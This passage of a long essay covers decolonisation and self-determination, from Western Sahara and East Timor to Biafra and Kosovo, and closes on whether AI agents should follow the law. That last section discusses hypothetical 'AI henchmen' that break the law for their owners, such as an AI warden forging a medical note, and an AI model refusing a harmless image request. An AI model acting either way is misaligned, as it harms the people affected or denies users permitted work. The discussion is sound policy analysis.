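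Some veterans want much more from Britain. The Mau Mau Original Trust, a lobby group, has demanded about $2.2 trillion, according to TRT World. In November 2026 the Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy asked whether the foreign secretary would meet veterans, survivors and their descendants. The answer of 4 December, in UK Parliament's *Kenya* (2026), was that there were "no current plans" for a meeting. It also mentioned the 2013 settlement and the transfer of digitised colonial archives to Kenya.

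In July 2026, veterans also asked President William Ruto to extend to them a compensation scheme for victims of recent protests, as Kariuki reported in *'Consider us too,' Mau Mau veterans tell Ruto*. The 2011 judgment gives their request awkward support, since an English court held that the colonial government's liability for torture had passed to Kenya. Githu Muigai, a Kenyan law professor, told the same court that under Kenyan law it had not.

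## Who was left out of the right

Kenya became independent within borders that British officials had drawn. In 1962 a British commission found that most people in the Somali-inhabited north-east wanted to join Somalia, but Britain left the area in Kenya, and some residents soon took up arms against the new government. The right to self-determination did not help them, because it belonged to the people of Kenya as a whole. This resulted from two rules, one defining which territories counted as colonies and another fixing the borders of the states that replaced them.

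### The sea and the colonial map

Resolution 1541 required a colony to be geographically separate from its ruler, which usually meant that a sea lay between them. *Political decolonization and self-determination* (Hillebrink, 2007) cites the jurist Rigo Sureda's description of the criteria as "salt water and skin pigmentation". The resolution also tied its definition of a colony to territories known to be "of the colonial type" in 1945. Kurds, Tibetans and Chechens, who were ruled from capitals on the same landmass, did not qualify.

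Belgium, which ruled the Congo, argued in the early 1950s that the Charter's duties towards dependent peoples should also cover indigenous groups inside independent states. This would have served Belgium's interests by spreading the criticism to other countries, but Belgium had a point, since foreign rule is just as hard to bear when the rulers come by land instead of by sea. Latin American and Asian governments rejected the idea, which would have put their own treatment of minorities under UN supervision. Resolution 1514 would probably have lost many of its 89 votes if it had used a wider definition.

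Under the rule of *uti possidetis*, a colony's borders become those of the new state. The Spanish American republics used this rule in the nineteenth century. In July 1964 African leaders meeting in Cairo pledged to respect the frontiers their countries had at independence. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, did not accept the pledge.

The International Court of Justice (1986) explained the rule in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, two former parts of French West Africa that disputed land along their border. Until 1960 the border had been a French administrative line, so the judges had to reconstruct it from French colonial law. Burkina Faso based part of its claim on a 1935 letter and a 1925 map. The judges held that independence turned the line into an international frontier exactly as it stood at that moment, and did not restore any earlier border.

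The judges said the purpose was to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles" over borders after the colonial power left. This fear was reasonable. When Britain divided India in 1947, more than ten million people fled across the new borders, and by most estimates hundreds of thousands died. Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, and almost any new border there would create another minority with its own grievance. Mali and Burkina Faso fought a short war in December 1985, while their case was pending.

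The judges admitted that at first sight the rule preserving colonial borders "conflicts outright" with self-determination. They answered that African states had wisely consented to these borders because they needed stability. But the consent came from governments, which had inherited their power along with the borders. If a colonial border had put a group in a state it did not want to join, independence replaced one ruler it had not chosen with another.

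The rule is therefore easier to defend as a way of keeping the peace than as an expression of what peoples wanted. It can also protect a people against its departing ruler, as it did when the Court treated the Chagos islands as part of Mauritius. It does not prevent changes by agreement, as when Sudan let its south vote to leave in 2011.

### Having the right and winning independence

A people does not need a right to independence to become independent, and having the right does not guarantee that it will. In the table, "covered" means that the UN treated the territory as a colony or a similar dependency.

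| | Became independent | Did not become independent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the right | Algeria, East Timor | Western Sahara, West Papua |
| Not covered, or not clearly | Bangladesh | Biafra |

Algeria is the simplest case, since its people won independence about eighteen months after the General Assembly recognised their right to it.

### Western Sahara

Spain proclaimed a protectorate on part of the Saharan coast in 1884. From 1966 the General Assembly repeatedly called on Spain to let the inhabitants decide their future in a referendum under UN auspices. Morocco and Mauritania agreed to a vote while insisting that the territory was theirs. In December 1974 the Assembly asked Spain to postpone the vote. It also asked the International Court of Justice whether the territory had belonged to no one when Spain colonised it and, if not, what its legal ties had been with Morocco and with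 the society from which Mauritania later emerged.

In its advisory opinion *Western Sahara* (1975), the International Court of Justice unanimously found that the territory had not been terra nullius, or land belonging to no one, when Spain colonized it. Its nomadic tribes had chiefs who could represent them, and Spain had made agreements with those chiefs. The court also found that some tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, and that the nomads' rights to land had linked the territory with Mauritania. But neither tie amounted to sovereignty over the territory or affected the inhabitants' right to decide its future through the "free and genuine expression of the will of the peoples". The court assessed the old ties by the law of the 1880s and the inhabitants' right by modern law, as the intertemporal rule requires.

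King Hassan II of Morocco stressed the ties of allegiance and announced a march into Western Sahara. About 350,000 Moroccans joined it in November 1975, and Spain agreed to hand administration of the territory to Morocco and Mauritania. The Polisario Front fought both countries. Mauritania withdrew in 1979, and Morocco now controls about 80 percent of the territory.

In 1988 Morocco and Polisario accepted a plan for a referendum on whether to choose independence or integration with Morocco. The UN set up a mission in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare the vote. The vote never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was eligible.

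In October 2025 the Security Council moved towards Morocco's position on Western Sahara. The United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025) records that Resolution 2797 passed by 11 votes to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining and Algeria not voting. The Council called for talks "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal", a 2007 plan for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty, but also for a solution that provided for the people's self-determination. Denmark voted in favour but said that this did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty.

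The Council on Foreign Relations blog post *Morocco's Victory on the Western Sahara* (2025) welcomed the resolution as an important win in Morocco's struggle to legitimise its sovereignty. Völkerrechtsblog's *the decolonisation that never was* complained that the Security Council was turning "a question of liberation into one of administration". Autonomy can be compatible with the right to self-determination, since Resolution 1541 allows a people to join another state. But the Sahrawis, the territory's indigenous people, would have to choose it freely, and a vote without independence on the ballot would hardly show that they had.

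A year later the Council could not agree. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed a draft that treated autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the "only feasible solution" and removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft to extend the mission unchanged then received three votes in favor, one against and 11 abstentions, according to Fakti's *Russia and the US blocked each others resolutions on Western Sahara*. Because the Russian draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, the American vote against it was not a veto, although The Standard's *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (2026) called it one.

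The mission's mandate expired the next day. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said its departure "does not abrogate" the people's "inalienable right to self-determination", as allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* reports. Both sides claimed success. Morocco saw the outcome as a step towards closing the matter at the UN, while a Polisario official saw it as a defeat for Moroccan attempts to obstruct self-determination, according to allAfrica's *Without UN Observers, Western Sahara Risks Military Escalation* (2026). On 10 November Polisario's leader declared a general mobilisation.

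### West Papua and East Timor

The International Court of Justice noted in 1975 that the General Assembly had not always insisted on consulting a colony's inhabitants, either because the Assembly did not consider them a "people" or because it thought a consultation unnecessary. Ifni, a Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast, passed to Morocco in 1969 without a referendum. Hillebrink points out that the Assembly has applied Resolution 1514 to Gibraltar and the Falkland Islands without declaring their inhabitants peoples, apparently because neighbouring states claim both territories. In 1967 Gibraltarians voted by 12,138 to 44 to stay with Britain, and the Assembly declared that the referendum contravened its resolutions.

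In West Papua, the UN General Assembly accepted a vote that fell far below its own standard for self-determination. In 1962 the Netherlands agreed, under American pressure, to hand over western New Guinea, which Indonesia had claimed since independence. The agreement promised the Papuans an act of self-determination by the end of 1969, open to all adults in accordance with international practice. Indonesia instead arranged for about a thousand selected delegates to decide for some 800,000 people. The delegates met in local assemblies under close official control and voted unanimously to stay with Indonesia.

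Resolution 1541 provides that a people joining another state should decide by "informed and democratic processes, impartially conducted and based on universal adult suffrage". The UN's representative expressed reservations about the Papuan vote, but the General Assembly took note of the outcome in November 1969 by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. Taking note is weaker than approving, but it ended the UN's involvement. Papuans who still want independence have had to campaign to reopen the question.

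Indonesia never got the same acceptance in East Timor, a Portuguese colony that it invaded in December 1975 and annexed the following year. The Security Council and the Assembly called on it to withdraw. Support weakened, and the Assembly's 1982 resolution passed by only 50 votes to 46, with 50 abstentions. Australia recognised the annexation and made a treaty with Indonesia on the seabed's oil and gas. When Portugal challenged that treaty, the Court declined in 1995 to rule because Indonesia was not a party to the case, but it confirmed that the East Timorese still had a right to self-determination.

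East Timor's chance for independence came after Suharto, Indonesia's longtime ruler, fell in 1998. His successor, B. J. Habibie, agreed to a vote run by the UN, and in August 1999, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed many people and destroyed much of the territory before an Australian-led force arrived. East Timor became independent in May 2002.

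The East Timorese kept their right to self-determination through 24 years of Indonesian occupation, but it did not protect them. A truth commission later estimated that at least 100,000 people died from killings, hunger and illness connected with the conflict. The right did keep the annexation from being treated as settled. Because the UN still regarded Portugal as the administering power, Portugal could negotiate the terms of the vote with Indonesia, and the East Timorese did not first have to prove that they were a people.

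### Biafra

In 1966 mobs and soldiers in northern Nigeria killed thousands of Igbo, whose home region is in the south-east. More than a million people fled there. On 30 May 1967 the region's military governor, Odumegwu Ojukwu, declared it independent as the Republic of Biafra.

International law gave the Biafrans almost no support, because they did not live in a colony and Nigeria's people had already become independent as a whole in 1960. The Organization of African Unity condemned secession and backed Nigeria. Only five states recognised Biafra, including Tanzania, whose president, Julius Nyerere, had sponsored the Cairo pledge on borders in 1964. He argued that a state exists to protect its people and that the Igbo had lost that protection in Nigeria.

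Biafra surrendered in January 1970, after a war and a blockade that killed at least half a million people, mostly through hunger. That month, the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, said the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state. Nigeria's ruler, Yakubu Gowon, offered the defeated side a general amnesty, but as in Algeria, the amnesty did not make the rebellion lawful.

Nyerere's argument is difficult to dismiss, because the Biafrans had more reason to fear their government than people in many colonies had. But millions of Biafra's people belonged to minorities such as the Ijaw, Efik and Ibibio. Many of them did not want to live in an Igbo-led state, and much of the oil lay under their land. Recognizing Biafra's right to secede would have raised the question of whether these minorities could secede in turn, and where partition would end.

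### Why states accepted Bangladesh

Pakistan became independent in 1947 in two parts, with about 1,600 kilometres of India between them. The eastern part looked much like a colony, since most of its people were Bengalis while West Pakistanis dominated the army and the government. It might well have passed the test of separateness and ethnic distinctness, but the UN did not list it as a non-self-governing territory. Its people were formally equal citizens of a state that had emerged from British rule.

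In December 1970 the Awami League, a Bengali party demanding autonomy, won a majority in Pakistan's national assembly. The military government would not let it take power, and in March 1971 the army began a campaign of mass killing in the east. Bengali leaders declared independence, and some ten million refugees fled to India. India armed Bengali fighters, went to war with Pakistan in December and forced the Pakistani army in the east to surrender within two weeks.

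The Bengalis had a possible legal argument under the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, which protects the territorial integrity of states whose governments represent the whole people without distinction of race, creed or colour. One can infer that a government loses this protection if it cancels an election result and massacres the winners' supporters. But the declaration does not state this explicitly, and during the war the General Assembly voted by 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops, not for Bangladesh's independence.

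Most governments recognised Bangladesh in 1972 mainly because Pakistan had lost the territory and had no realistic prospect of regaining it. India withdrew its troops by March of that year, which made it harder to call the new state an Indian puppet. The election had shown that Bangladesh's leaders had public support, and after the killings few governments could expect Bengalis to accept Pakistani rule again. Recognition also set a limited precedent, since few other secessionist regions were so far from the rest of their country. China vetoed Bangladesh's admission to the UN in 1972, and Bangladesh joined in 1974, after Pakistan had recognised it.

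### Quebec and Kosovo

In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. The Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the province could secede unilaterally. The Court's August 1998 answer is still among the clearest statements of how far the right to self-determination extends outside colonies.

The judges distinguished internal self-determination, which a people exercises within its existing state, from external self-determination, which can mean independence. They accepted an external right for colonies and for peoples under foreign domination. They left open whether it also belongs to a people whose state blocks any meaningful self-government, a claim known as remedial secession. Quebec fit none of these categories, since its people had free elections and regularly held the highest offices in Canada. The judges added that a clear majority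 for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate, but they based this duty on Canada's constitution, not international law.

The judges also considered what would happen if Quebec successfully seceded anyway. Other states might recognise it, and the illegal act might then gain legal status. They compared this to a squatter who eventually becomes the owner of land because of what happened after he moved in, which doesn't mean he had a right to move in.

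Kosovo became a test of the idea of remedial secession because Serbian forces had killed and expelled many of its Albanian inhabitants in 1998 and 1999. After nearly nine years of UN administration, Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. At Serbia's request, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration accorded with international law. In July 2010 the Court answered by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law, which contains no general ban on declarations of independence.

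This answer was narrow, because a declaration of independence can be legal without creating a state. The judges noted that states disagreed sharply about whether a right to remedial secession exists, and they declined to decide the question. More than 100 states have recognised Kosovo, but Serbia has not, and Kosovo is not a member of the UN. Kosovo doesn't fit neatly into any cell of the table, because its right to independence and its success in achieving it are both still disputed.

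### Does international law only ratify winners?

Algeria and Biafra are weak evidence for the cynical view that winning a war decides whether a people is later found to have had the right. Algeria was a colony and won, while Biafra was not a colony and lost, so both cases also fit the view that the right depends on colonial status and not on the result of the war.

Western Sahara is better evidence because the two views predict different outcomes there, and the actual outcome counts against the cynic's view. Morocco has held most of the territory for decades and has the support of three permanent members of the Security Council, yet the UN still says that the people have a right to self-determination. East Timor also counts against the cynic's view, since its people kept the right throughout the years when Indonesia appeared to have won. West Papua, in the same row, supports the cynic's view,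 because the General Assembly accepted the result of a vote that Indonesia, the new ruler, had controlled.

Recognising a state is different from declaring that its people had a right to create it, as the Canadian judges' example of the squatter shows, so Bangladesh does not support the claim. Governments accepted Bangladesh as a fact, and few of them needed to decide whether the Bengalis had been entitled to secede in March 1971. Even control of a territory does not always bring recognition. The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 and held power for about fourteen years, but no state formally recognised it, because it denied self-determination to the African majority.

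The cynical view is more convincing about who wrote the rules. Only states could vote on Resolution 1541 and the Cairo pledge, and many of them contained groups that might want to leave. They chose a definition that covered Europe's overseas colonies and excluded nearly all of those groups. The Igbo and the Somalis of Kenya were therefore excluded before they took up arms.

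## Whether later approval can justify an earlier act

The British colonial government in Kenya hanged Dedan Kimathi in 1957, and fifty years later independent Kenya put up a statue of him. Either one of the two governments misjudged his rebellion, or events after his death turned a wrongful rebellion into an admirable one. There are four main ways to explain the change in judgment, and each is hard to reconcile with some cases.

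### A right that existed all along

The simplest explanation is that Kenyans always had a right to govern themselves and the law recognized it late. On this view, the statue corrected an error but did not make anything newly legitimate. Holzgrefe and Keohane (2003), in *Humanitarian Intervention*, call such theories naturalist because they hold that people discover moral norms between nations, whereas consensualist theories hold that people create these norms by agreeing to them.

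The claim that later approval recognised a right the rebels already had fails in law for most of the early ones. The International Court of Justice read Resolution 1514 as declaring an existing right, but that reading does not extend back to 1945, and probably not to 1954. The moral claim is much stronger. Hardly anyone thinks slavery was acceptable until the day it was abolished, and it would be just as odd to think that governing people without their consent was acceptable until the resolution was adopted on 14 December 1960.

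Defenders of the moral claim often want it to justify more than it does, though. A worker whose employer owes him wages has a right to the money, but this doesn't entitle him to burn down the factory. Likewise, a right to independence did not justify the killings at Lari.

### A right that governments made

On the consensualist explanation, the right began when enough states accepted it, so the FLN's fighters of November 1954 acted without it. This matches the intertemporal rule, but the right might never have formed if nobody had defied the old rules. Goodin (2005), in *Toward an International Rule of Law*, points out that the only way to propose an amendment to customary international law is to break it. On this view, the people who benefit from the right would owe it to earlier rebels whom it does not cover.

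A consensualist can answer that the first rebels deserve admiration even though they lacked a legal right. That is reasonable, but the admiration then needs some basis other than the later norm.

The harder problem is that governments sometimes approve the wrong thing. The General Assembly, for example, let Indonesia's staged vote in West Papua stand. If approval by states were enough for legitimacy, the Assembly's decision would have largely legitimated Indonesian rule there, which few admirers of Resolution 1514 would accept.

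The political theorist Adom Getachew disputes the history that both explanations tend to take for granted, in which self-determination was a Western principle, associated above all with President Woodrow Wilson, and the colonies merely claimed their share of it. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), Getachew argues that Wilson's version was compatible with empire and racial hierarchy, and that Nkrumah, Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria and other anti-colonial thinkers created a new one. They described empire as a kind of enslavement built into the international order, so ending it required changes in relations between states as well as independence for the colonies. This is why several of them also tried to build regional federations and, in the 1970s, demanded a new international economic order.

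If Getachew is right, it is misleading to say that the law caught up, because the states that wrote the earlier law had not been moving toward a right to self-determination. In 1920 the Åland jurists refused to treat self-determination as law even for Europeans, which supports her view. The wording of Resolution 1514 partly supports the older account, because its sponsors presented it as a continuation of the Charter, perhaps for tactical reasons, since governments find it hard to vote against a text they have already signed. Her argument concerns who created the political and legal right, and someone who accepts all of it can still believe that a moral right existed before anyone put it into words.

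### A people that signs itself into existence

Both explanations assume that a people already exists to hold the right. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida questioned this in a 1976 lecture on the American Declaration of Independence. Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013) quotes his conclusion that "the signature invents the signer." The men who signed claimed to represent the people of the colonies, but until they signed, that people did not exist as a political body that could have appointed them.

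Derrida was using a distinction from J. L. Austin, a philosopher of language. A constative statement describes how things are, and a performative one does something, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". A declaration of independence seems to do both. If the colonies were already free, the signers had no need to free them, and if they were not, the signers had no authority to do so. In Derrida's view, the declaration works because nobody can decide whether it describes the colonies' freedom or creates it.

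The Indonesian proclamation of 1945 fits Derrida's account well. It begins "We, the people of Indonesia", but only Sukarno and Hatta signed it, "in the name of the people of Indonesia", and no election had authorised them. Derrida would say that a founding text cannot be simply declaratory or constitutive, although lawyers who ask which it is expect it to be one or the other.

Other theorists have tried to explain where the authority comes from. Honig (1991), in *Declarations of independence*, compares Derrida with Hannah Arendt and finds Arendt too quick to dismiss the American Declaration's appeal to truths beyond politics. Honig thinks Derrida understood better that founders need such an appeal but cannot justify it. *Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* uses another of Austin's ideas, the perlocutionary act, which works through its effect on an audience.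 Persuading someone is an example, because it fails if the listener is unmoved. By this account, the Indonesians' response to the proclamation was what mattered in 1945, and many of them fought for it.

Derrida's account fits every founding equally well unless we also consider how others respond. The white government of Southern Rhodesia borrowed phrases from the American declaration for its own in 1965, and the leaders of Biafra and the South Moluccas also spoke for peoples they were partly creating. Kitus (2021), in *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida*, rereads the lecture using Derrida's later work on the countersignature and argues that legitimacy undermines any power's attempt to found itself, which in practice means that someone else must also sign.

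Algerians approved independence after the war, in the referendum of July 1962. The vote is the best evidence that they shared the FLN's cause. It is weaker evidence that the FLN was entitled to speak for them during the war, because the FLN had killed supporters of the rival Algerian movement and the ballot offered no choice of leaders.

### Success as a justification

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the outcome a much larger role. In "Moral Luck", first published in 1976, he imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in Tahiti. The painter cannot know whether he will produce anything great. Williams argued that if anything can justify his choice, it is success, which comes later and depends partly on luck.

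Thomas Nagel applied the idea to revolutions in a companion paper. He thought that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and worse repression, its leaders would still have made a noble attempt but would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots.

One objection is that this excuses any victor, so that Indonesia's invasion of East Timor would have become right if Indonesia had kept the territory. Williams partly avoids this by distinguishing bad luck from outside, such as an injury on the way to Tahiti, from a failure of the project itself, such as the painter turning out to have no talent. Only the second shows that the choice was a mistake. By the same reasoning, Biafra's defeat under blockade does not show that the Igbo were wrong to want a state. But a movement that wins independence and then sets up a dictatorship may have failed at its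 own project, if the project was freedom.

Williams also denied that success gives the painter an answer to the people he has wronged. His wife can still complain, however good the pictures are. Algerian independence might allow Zohra Drif to look back on her part in the war without regret, but it gives her no answer to the customers her bomb maimed in the Milk Bar. With these limits, his theory no longer excuses every victor, and it justifies much less than a victorious movement usually claims.

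A cruder version counts only lives. As Holzgrefe and Keohane explain, an act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences, could approve of Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda because it saved more people than it killed. The same utilitarian could condemn India's intervention in Bangladesh based on one lawyer's claim that more people died in the weeks of liberation than before. But that condemnation depends entirely on a claim that is hard to reconcile with most estimates of the earlier massacres.

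Nobody can calculate whether the Algerian war did more good than harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Tunisia and Morocco became independent in 1956 with far less bloodshed, but France let them go partly because it wanted its troops for Algeria. Their example is therefore limited evidence that Algerians could have gained independence by waiting.

### Breaking the law in order to change it

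People deciding whether to rebel cannot know how the rebellion will turn out. Allen Buchanan and Robert Goodin, two philosophers of international law, have proposed tests that would-be rebels could apply beforehand.

Buchanan, in *From Nuremburg to Kosovo*, argues that illegal reform need not betray the rule of law or impose a private morality on others, but he accepts that it needs strong justification. It needs more if the existing system is fairly just, legitimate and close to the rule of law, and if the act violates one of the system's most basic sound principles. It needs less if the act is likely to improve the system greatly, especially in protecting human rights. According to Neubauer (2009), in *State Civil Disobedience*, Buchanan's examples include the British navy's illegal seizure of foreign slave ships in the nineteenth century.

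Buchanan's account concerns violations of international law, but the independence movements mostly broke colonial law. International law in 1954 neither permitted nor forbade rebellion. His account therefore applies directly to the states that helped the rebels and only by analogy to the rebels.

The analogy supports the anti-colonial movements' cause, since a legal system with special courts, unequal votes and detention without trial has a weak claim to obedience, but it does not support all their methods. The rule against killing civilians is as basic as any, and reforming the law on colonies did not require anyone to break it. On Buchanan's account, then, a strike in Accra needs little justification, an attack on an army post in Algeria needs much more, and the killings at Lari and Melouza could hardly be justified at all.

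Buchanan also objects to reformers who stretch the law until it seems to permit what they want. India did this over Goa when it argued that it could not commit aggression across a frontier that did not legally exist. India would have been more honest to admit that it broke the Charter's rules on force to end a colony that Portugal refused to discuss.

Goodin proposes three conditions, taken from the theory of civil disobedience, for telling would-be lawmakers from ordinary lawbreakers. Would-be lawmakers must break the law openly, accept the legal consequences, and be prepared to have the same rules applied to them as to everyone else.

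Gandhi fully met the first two in 1922. The FLN published its aims on the day of the rising but hid its members, which seems forgivable, since guerrillas who identify themselves are likely to be caught or killed. But it was not open about its worst acts, and blamed the French army for its massacre near Melouza. Mau Mau depended on secret oaths, so it meets the condition even less well.

Accepting the consequences meant a possible sentence of transportation for life for Gandhi and the guillotine for Fernand Iveton. It is unclear whether a colonial subject owed such acceptance to a court he had no part in creating. In *Can Political Institutions Commit Civil Disobedience?*, Scheuerman (2020) notes that some liberals designed the theory of non-violent disobedience for more or less democratic societies and often concede that violent resistance may be justified in a dictatorship. A fairer condition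 for Algeria would be accepting the laws of war, which bound both sides. The provisional government did this on paper when it acceded to the Geneva Conventions.

The third condition is the most revealing because the movements later held power and had to decide whether others could use the rule they had relied on. Whether they met it depends on how the rule is stated. If the rule was that every people may choose its own political status, nearly all the new states broke it by suppressing separatists. They could reply that they had claimed independence only for whole colonies within existing borders.

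Indonesia violated even the narrower rule. East Timor and western New Guinea were both overseas European colonies, and Indonesia denied them the free choice it had demanded for itself. Algeria has a better record, having supported self-determination for Western Sahara for decades against Morocco, a powerful neighbour.

None of the three conditions mentions violence, so a movement could meet them all and still bomb a bus. The last condition does limit violence somewhat, however. Like the FLN, the OAS planted bombs in Algiers for a cause it thought just, and the FLN would never have accepted a rule that allowed both sides to do so. Neubauer distinguishes violent from nonviolent resistance more firmly, arguing that civil disobedience generally breaks minor rules to defend basic rights, while violent resistance violates some basic rights to defend others.

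### What an official in Algiers could have known

The people who enforced colonial law also had to act without knowing the outcome. But a well-read French official in Algiers in November 1954 would have had quite a lot of evidence about whether later generations would condemn the law he was applying.

| What he could have read | Why it did not settle the matter for Algeria |
|---|---|
| The UN Charter, whose French text mentions a *droit* of peoples | The Charter also protects domestic affairs, and France treated Algeria as domestic |
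| Resolution 637 of 1952 | It was a recommendation, and France had never listed Algeria as a non-self-governing territory |
| The draft human rights covenants, which the UN's Commission on Human Rights finished in 1954 with self-determination in the first article of each | They were drafts, and governments were still arguing over them |
| News of independence in India and Indonesia | Neither had been governed as part of the ruler's home country |
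| The preamble to France's 1946 constitution, which promised to lead dependent peoples to self-government | Article 1 declared the Republic indivisible |

Recent events also gave mixed evidence about whether France would give up Algeria. In July 1954 Mendès France ended the war in Vietnam and promised Tunisia internal autonomy, but by November he was insisting that Algeria was French. An official could reasonably have concluded that even a government willing to give up colonies did not consider Algeria a colony.

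The trend towards independence was visible in 1954, but he could not have known its limits, so the trend alone was not a good reason to discount these legal distinctions. A colleague in Martinique could have read the same documents and confidently forecast that Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Réunion would all become independent within ten years. That forecast would have been wrong. France had made the four territories into departments in 1946, after long colonial histories that included slavery, and they are still French today.

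The official therefore could not have known that Algerians would gain a recognised right to independence, but he could have seen that the question was open. That was already a reason to avoid irreversible penalties. Iveton had already been executed when the amnesty came in 1962.

French law already prohibited torture, so officials could see that it was wrong without predicting how it would later be judged. Paul Teitgen, a senior official responsible for the police in Algiers, offered his resignation in March 1957 after seeing marks on detainees like those the Gestapo had left on him. He relied on the law of his day and his own experience of torture, without joining the FLN's side or working out a theory of self-determination.

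### The movements that history did not vindicate

Gandhi, Nkrumah and Kenyatta were all put on trial and later highly honoured, but their cases do not show that prisoners of conscience tend to be right in the end. Drawing that conclusion from them would be survivorship bias, because it overlooks the prisoners who were forgotten.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 movements break the law for a political cause and later opinion vindicates ten of them. If popular histories cover all ten but only five of the other 90, two-thirds of the movements a reader knows about will have been vindicated, compared with one-tenth of all the movements.

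Nobody has properly counted such movements, and a count would be difficult because there is no agreed test of vindication. But forgotten ones are easy to find in the same countries. In August 1949 Darul Islam, an Islamic movement that had fought the Dutch, proclaimed its own state in West Java. It fought the Indonesian republic until 1962, and few people outside Indonesia have heard of it. The generals who attempted the 1961 coup in Algiers and the members of the OAS also broke the law for what they considered a higher duty, and their prison memoirs are no less sincere than those of the nationalists.

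The winners also help to decide who counts as vindicated. A successful movement controls the schools, the street names and the country's vote at the UN, while a defeated one may not be able to publish. Even fighting on the winning side does not always bring recognition. In independent Kenya, Mau Mau veterans waited forty years for a government that wanted to honour them.

There is a matching bias toward remembering obedience that now looks wrong. Historians of empire write about the magistrate who jailed a future president, but they have little reason to mention one who jailed an ordinary murderer, or the conscripts in Algeria who obeyed the law by refusing to join the generals' coup in 1961. Hardly anyone now thinks those conscripts should have joined it.

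## What an AI bound to the law of its day would do

When Paul Teitgen offered to resign over torture in Algiers, he could withhold work that the French state needed. Governments are now preparing to hand part of such work to AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks such as searching records, sending orders and filing documents. Whether an agent would refuse an order depends on how its developers designed it. One proposal is that it should refuse whatever the law forbids. Decolonisation is a hard test for this proposal, because colonial law forbade the demand for independence.

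### Loyal agents and law-following agents

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, compares two designs for an agent that is loyal to the person or body it works for. A law-following AI refuses illegal actions even when its user or owner orders them. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its owner. A competent henchman avoids crimes that are easy to trace and would get its owner into trouble, but it has no other reason to obey the law. The article likens it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares about the law only because of the penalties.

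They worry most about AI henchmen in government. An official who violates someone's rights risks prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no freedom or money to lose. In their example, a prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and some states are almost completely immune from lawsuits.

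A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this dependence protects against tyranny, and that replacing these people with AI henchmen would weaken the protection. They would therefore require proof that an AI agent follows the law before a government deploys it in a sensitive post.

Colonial history supports much of this argument, because some of the worst things colonial forces did, such as the executions at Rawagede and the torture in Algiers, were illegal at the time. An agent that strictly followed French law in 1957 would have refused to record Maurice Audin's death as an escape.

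An AI agent bound to colonial law would have restrained officials who broke that law, but it would also have made the law easier to enforce. In Algeria, it would have processed the order for Fernand Iveton's execution, because a court had sentenced him under the law in force. In Kenya, it would have prepared detention orders under the emergency regulations and the paperwork for most of the hangings.

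### An argument that assumes a republic

An AI could follow its developer's ethical values instead of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is harder to justify, because a few companies would be imposing their views on everyone else. They cite the early 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. They argue that law has sources most people recognise, rules that are usually clearer than ethical maxims, and courts to settle disagreements. In a republic it also has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". They point out that American laws need the approval of legislators chosen by different electorates and that judges can review them.

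The argument from legitimacy depends on the words "in a republic", and colonial subjects did not live in one. Indians did not elect the government that put section 124A into their penal code. Algerian Muslims voted in unequal and rigged elections, and Africans in Kenya had no elected members in the colony's legislature when the Emergency began. For these people, the law was also a set of values that a small group of outsiders had chosen for them.

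Colonial law had practical advantages even though the people it governed had not consented to it. Its codes were published, lawyers could interpret them, and there were courts of appeal. Gandhi knew in advance what he would be convicted of. But clear rules and settled procedures are also useful to an unelected government, so they cannot replace the missing consent.

The authors write mainly about the United States. They do not claim that law should be an AI's only constraint or that AI should never reason about morality. They also leave several questions open, each of which is harder to answer for a colony.

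One question is which laws an AI agent must follow. People who propose binding AI to the law care much more about murder and the constitution than about jaywalking, and suggest concentrating on foundational laws such as the central parts of criminal law. Those could still include laws against sedition, which colonial governments regarded as one of the most serious crimes.

An AI agent bound to the law would also need to know whose interpretation counts. If it relied on its own, it might reach radical conclusions and destabilise the legal order. It could instead predict how a court would rule, provided it ignored the possibility of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind governments never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether an agent working in that branch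 could reject one. The colonial governor of Kenya had even more control, since he could issue the regulations as well as apply them.

The authors also doubt that an agent should refuse every action it predicts may be unlawful, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. This concession is important because the independence movements changed the law partly by breaking it.

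### What to do with an unjust law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), whose 17 authors include O'Keefe, surveys research on using law to guide the design of AI systems. It too bases the legitimacy of law on democratic institutions, and it treats compliance with the law as a minimum standard to which developers should add others.

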